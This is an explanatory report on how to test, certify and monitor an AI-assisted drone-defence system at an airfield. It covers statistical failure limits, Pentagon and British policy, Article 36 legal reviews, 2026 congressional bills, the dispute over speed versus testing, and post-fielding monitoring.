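The million simulated cases put an upper limit of 0.0003% on the system's error rate. If operators miss 5% of errors, that means one mistaken shot in about 1,800 years. But the 300 live flights show only that the error rate is below 1%, and operators missed 3 of 60 errors, so their true miss rate could be as high as 12%. At those limits, the testers can't rule out four or five mistaken shots a year.

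The large gap between these figures comes mostly from the simulator. Another 300 live flights would only halve the higher figure. The testers would probably learn more by comparing the radar recordings from the first 300 flights with the simulator's predictions, because each flight produces only one pass-or-fail result but hundreds of radar measurements.

The claim about automatic mode is the weakest. Even if the 25 raids were independent, they would only put an upper limit of 11% on the share of raids that go wrong. The commander could field the defence with automatic mode disabled while the testers run more raids. An assurance case supports only a stated use, so a narrower use needs less evidence.

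An assurance case can also be flawed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The airfield should therefore pay an independent reviewer to look for faults in the case, and publish the reviewer's objections with it.

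### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of Defense's directive sets no failure rate for its standard of "sufficient confidence". It refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It also makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so particular programmes may have numerical thresholds. At the airfield, the engineers and the commander would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and justify it.

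Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing it. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions
- operators can understand it and can switch its functions on and off
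- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have completed a legal review
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, inputs and use

The airfield's defence would probably be exempt from both reviews. Without automatic mode, it is semi-autonomous because an operator selects every target, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. With automatic mode, it may still qualify for an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed installation against saturation attacks.

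To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An interceptor launched at a drone 2 km away reaches it in about 13 seconds. An operator watching thirty such launches at once would have less than half a second for each. If tests show that operators can't stop a wrong shot in time, the defence should lose the exemption for operator-supervised weapons.

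The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive still requires realistic developmental and operational tests for systems that are exempt or receive a waiver, but senior officials do not have to check whether those tests were good enough.

The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect that December, gives testers more detailed instructions. That version does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. At the airfield, the manual would cover a camera recogniser trained on labelled images, but not the function that recommends whether to fire. Networks trained by reinforcement learning had already flown the XQ-58A more than a year before the manual took effect.

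The manual's advice on data is still useful for the function. The manual requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with their own data. The set must include conditions unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. The airfield's testers could add every exploit an adversary finds.

### British policy and international law

The main British policy is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in 2024. It covers the whole life of a system and makes named senior officials responsible for AI risks. It does not set a general acceptable failure rate.

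Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires member states, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but the Pentagon's directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

Lawyers depend on testers for much of the evidence they need to review a weapon. A weapon is unlawful if its users can't direct it at a specific military target. A reviewer can assess this for an artillery shell by looking at how widely the shells scatter, but for the airfield's target-selection function, the reviewer needs to know how often it picks the wrong object and whether that rate rises sharply in some conditions. The function could have a low average error rate and still misidentify nearly all medical drones.

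States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying any such weapon. The principles are not binding and include no standard for how much evidence is enough. In 2023 the states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026.

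### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office responsible for independent operational tests to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. The budget request for the following year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In January 2026, the Pentagon published an AI strategy that aims to give its staff new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The test manual and the directive on autonomous weapons are department policy, so the board may be able to waive their requirements.

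The airfield's team could fly 30 live trials a day, or 900 in 30 days, which would support a failure limit of about 0.33%. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 trials, which would take 100 days. The 30-day target was written with general AI models in mind, but those are much harder to test thoroughly than a function with 12 inputs.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials about 10 weapons and tools that use AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

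These answers are a poor guide to the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. Even if the ten were a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

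### Bills in Congress

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write much of the directive on these weapons into law. A board that can waive only non-statutory rules could then no longer waive those in the bill.

The bill requires a review before prototyping and another before fielding, and each approval expires after three years. It gives the decision to one under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree. The director of operational testing would have to "ensure" that a weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. No test can ensure that, so the director would still have to decide how much confidence is enough.

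The bill's exemptions may matter more to the airfield. Like the directive, the bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept saturation attacks. But the bill's testing requirements apply only to systems under its general policy, which doesn't cover these weapons. The airfield's automatic mode could therefore be exempt from the bill's tests as well as its reviews, and would depend on the directive for developmental and operational testing.

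The Senate Armed Services Committee included similar rules in its draft of the annual defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would give the new testing duties to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

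Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and other Democrats introduced separate bills. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee included substantial parts of one by Mark Kelly, which aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's efforts still leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

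The House passed its own version in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December, has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. That description would fit the airfield's defence. Other sections cover deputy directors for the operational test office, an alternative test pathway for selected programmes, and corridors for testing small drones.

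The December text also includes a repository of test assets and regional test hubs. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the repository in the House's earlier version would list government, academic and commercial sites that the armed forces could use for tests. More sites could ease the shortage of range time, but the armed forces would still need people to plan the tests and judge the results.

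### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he called the Pentagon's months- and years-long staffing and committee cycles unacceptable and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he announced a command for autonomous warfare and compared cheap drones to the longbows the English used to defeat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415.

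The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the command's nearest deadlines, which concern career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander.

People who want more caution argue that AI weapons could behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and quickly escalate a war. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks Congress for safeguards to ensure the Pentagon protects safety, acts ethically, and meets its legal obligations.

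Both sides are talking about lives lost, so a numerical example helps. Suppose thirty drones attack the airfield once a month. The old guns let three through each time, and the new defence would let one through. Over three more months of testing, six more drones would get through than if the new defence were fielded now.

But the function may have a flaw that the enemy would soon discover, and that would let all thirty drones through in one raid before the engineers could repair it. If the extra tests reveal the flaw first, they save 29 drones. The delay is worthwhile if

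(chance of such a flaw) × (chance that the tests find it) > 6/29, or about 21%

If the testers think there is a 30% chance of such a flaw, and that three more months of tests would find it half the time, the extra tests have a 15% chance of finding a flaw and the commander should field the defence now. If no raids are likely in those three months, waiting does little harm, and even a small chance of finding a flaw justifies it. The risk that the defence will fire on friendly aircraft is a further reason to keep testing. If the enemy is learning to beat the old guns, there is more reason to field the defence soon.

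Hegseth's argument is strong for an airfield under attack but much weaker for one at peace. Unlike a single deadline for everyone, a waiver for urgent military need can account for that difference. The commander could also field the system with limits, using the new function only for recommendations, keeping the old guns in place, and leaving automatic mode off while tests continue.

### When a change requires new tests

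The Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval, but it does not define "substantially". The U.S. Senate bill, which treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, has the same difficulty.

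For smaller changes, the directive uses the terms "operating state" and "state transition matrix". An operating state is a variable or list of variables that describes the system's status. The airfield's defence might have four such states. The matrix shows which states the system can move between.

| From | To standby | To recommending | To automatic | To safe hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | yes | no | yes |
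| Recommending | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Automatic | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Safe hold | yes | no | no | – |

When the defence detects a fault, it enters safe hold, in which it can't fire. An operator then has to return it to standby and restart it. If the engineers change the last row of the matrix so that the defence can go straight from safe hold to automatic once the fault clears, only one "no" becomes "yes", but the defence might resume firing at positions that are several seconds old. Tests of individual states could miss this, so under the directive a changed matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. If the engineers instead add a state, such as a camera-only mode for use during jamming, that state needs its own tests.

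These terms suit modes that engineers write by hand. Retraining the network may change the recommendation for any object in any state without changing anything in the table. The directive covers retraining under a more general rule that every change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features still work. The airfield should decide in advance what testing is appropriate, because a team in a hurry will be tempted to call every new version a small update.

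| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proof of the monitor, checks of the radar model | Network proofs, simulations, trained adversaries, failure limits |
| Move to a snowy base | Network proofs | Radar model, live trials, operators' performance |
| Enemy drones that fly at 120 m/s | Results for slower drones | Operating envelope, proofs for the wider range, adversaries, response times |
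| Faster interceptor | Tests of single recommendations | Monitor's turning distance, tests of whole engagements |

### Reusing proofs and tests

Engineers can sometimes carry a proof over to a changed network. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every object with a valid reply, the score for "engage" is at least 0.05 below the highest score. The engineers then store the weights with fewer digits, which changes each score by at most 0.02. In the worst case, the "engage" score rises by 0.02 and the highest score falls by 0.02, leaving a gap of 0.01, so "engage" still cannot have the highest score for any of these objects.

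The engineers have to prove that the 0.02 limit holds for every input, which means analysing the old and new networks together. This may be worthwhile after a small change to a large network. After full retraining, the scores will usually differ by much more than 0.02, so the engineers need a new proof. For the airfield's small network, they can run the verifier again instead.

Testers can also reuse old trials by replaying recorded sensor data through both versions of the function. The new version can fail in a case only if the old one also failed there, or if the old one was right and the new one is wrong. So

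new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases that only the new version gets wrong

Suppose the 95% upper limit on the old version's failure rate is 0.1%. The testers replay 100,000 recorded cases, and the two versions disagree on 200 of them. Experts examine those 200 and find 10 in which only the new version is wrong. The 95% upper limit on the share of such cases is about 0.017%, so the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.12%. Each limit could be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence. The experts had to judge only 200 cases instead of 100,000, and the testers did not have to fly another 2,995 trials.

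This works only if the recordings are a random sample of the same mix of conditions as the old trials. It also covers only single recommendations. In a whole engagement, one different recommendation changes everything that follows, so no recording shows what would have happened next.

Replays can't show how the system would handle a new enemy tactic, because the recordings don't contain it. Testing against old adversaries isn't enough either, as KataGo's losses after retraining showed. After each retraining, the airfield's testers should train several new adversaries, some starting from the old ones to save time and some from scratch.

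### Monitoring after fielding

The airfield will also need to notice unannounced changes, such as a drifting radar or a new kind of enemy drone. Counting serious errors is a slow way to do this. If the function wrongly recommends engaging 0.1% of the 3,650 friendly aircraft that send no valid reply, that is between three and four errors a year. If the airfield raises an alarm when it counts eight or more errors in a year, and the true rate doubles, the alarm has only a 45% chance of sounding within the year. Some errors may also go unnoticed.

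Tracking more common events gives an earlier warning. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft pass each day and the function normally refers 10% of them to the operator, or 60 in three days. If the share rises to 15%, there will be about 90 in three days, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The airfield can also track how often operators reject a recommendation, how often the monitor overrules the function, and how many objects have combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. A change in any of these measures doesn't prove that the function is failing, but it can help the testers choose which recordings to examine.

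A shared repository like the one in the Senate committee's draft would help most with exploits. If slow drones flying among birds get past one airfield's defenses, the first report should reach every other airfield using the same weights before the enemy attacks there. Crews therefore have to report near misses, even when nothing was damaged and the cause is unclear.

The commander should decide before fielding what will happen after such a report. For example, every airfield could switch off automatic mode and use the old guns against slow targets until engineers have repaired the function. The simulations, replays and verifier runs on the repaired version might take a day, and new adversaries perhaps a week. Another 300 live flights would take ten days. The commander could let the function make recommendations again after the first week, but he should keep automatic mode off until the live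 flights and further raids are complete.
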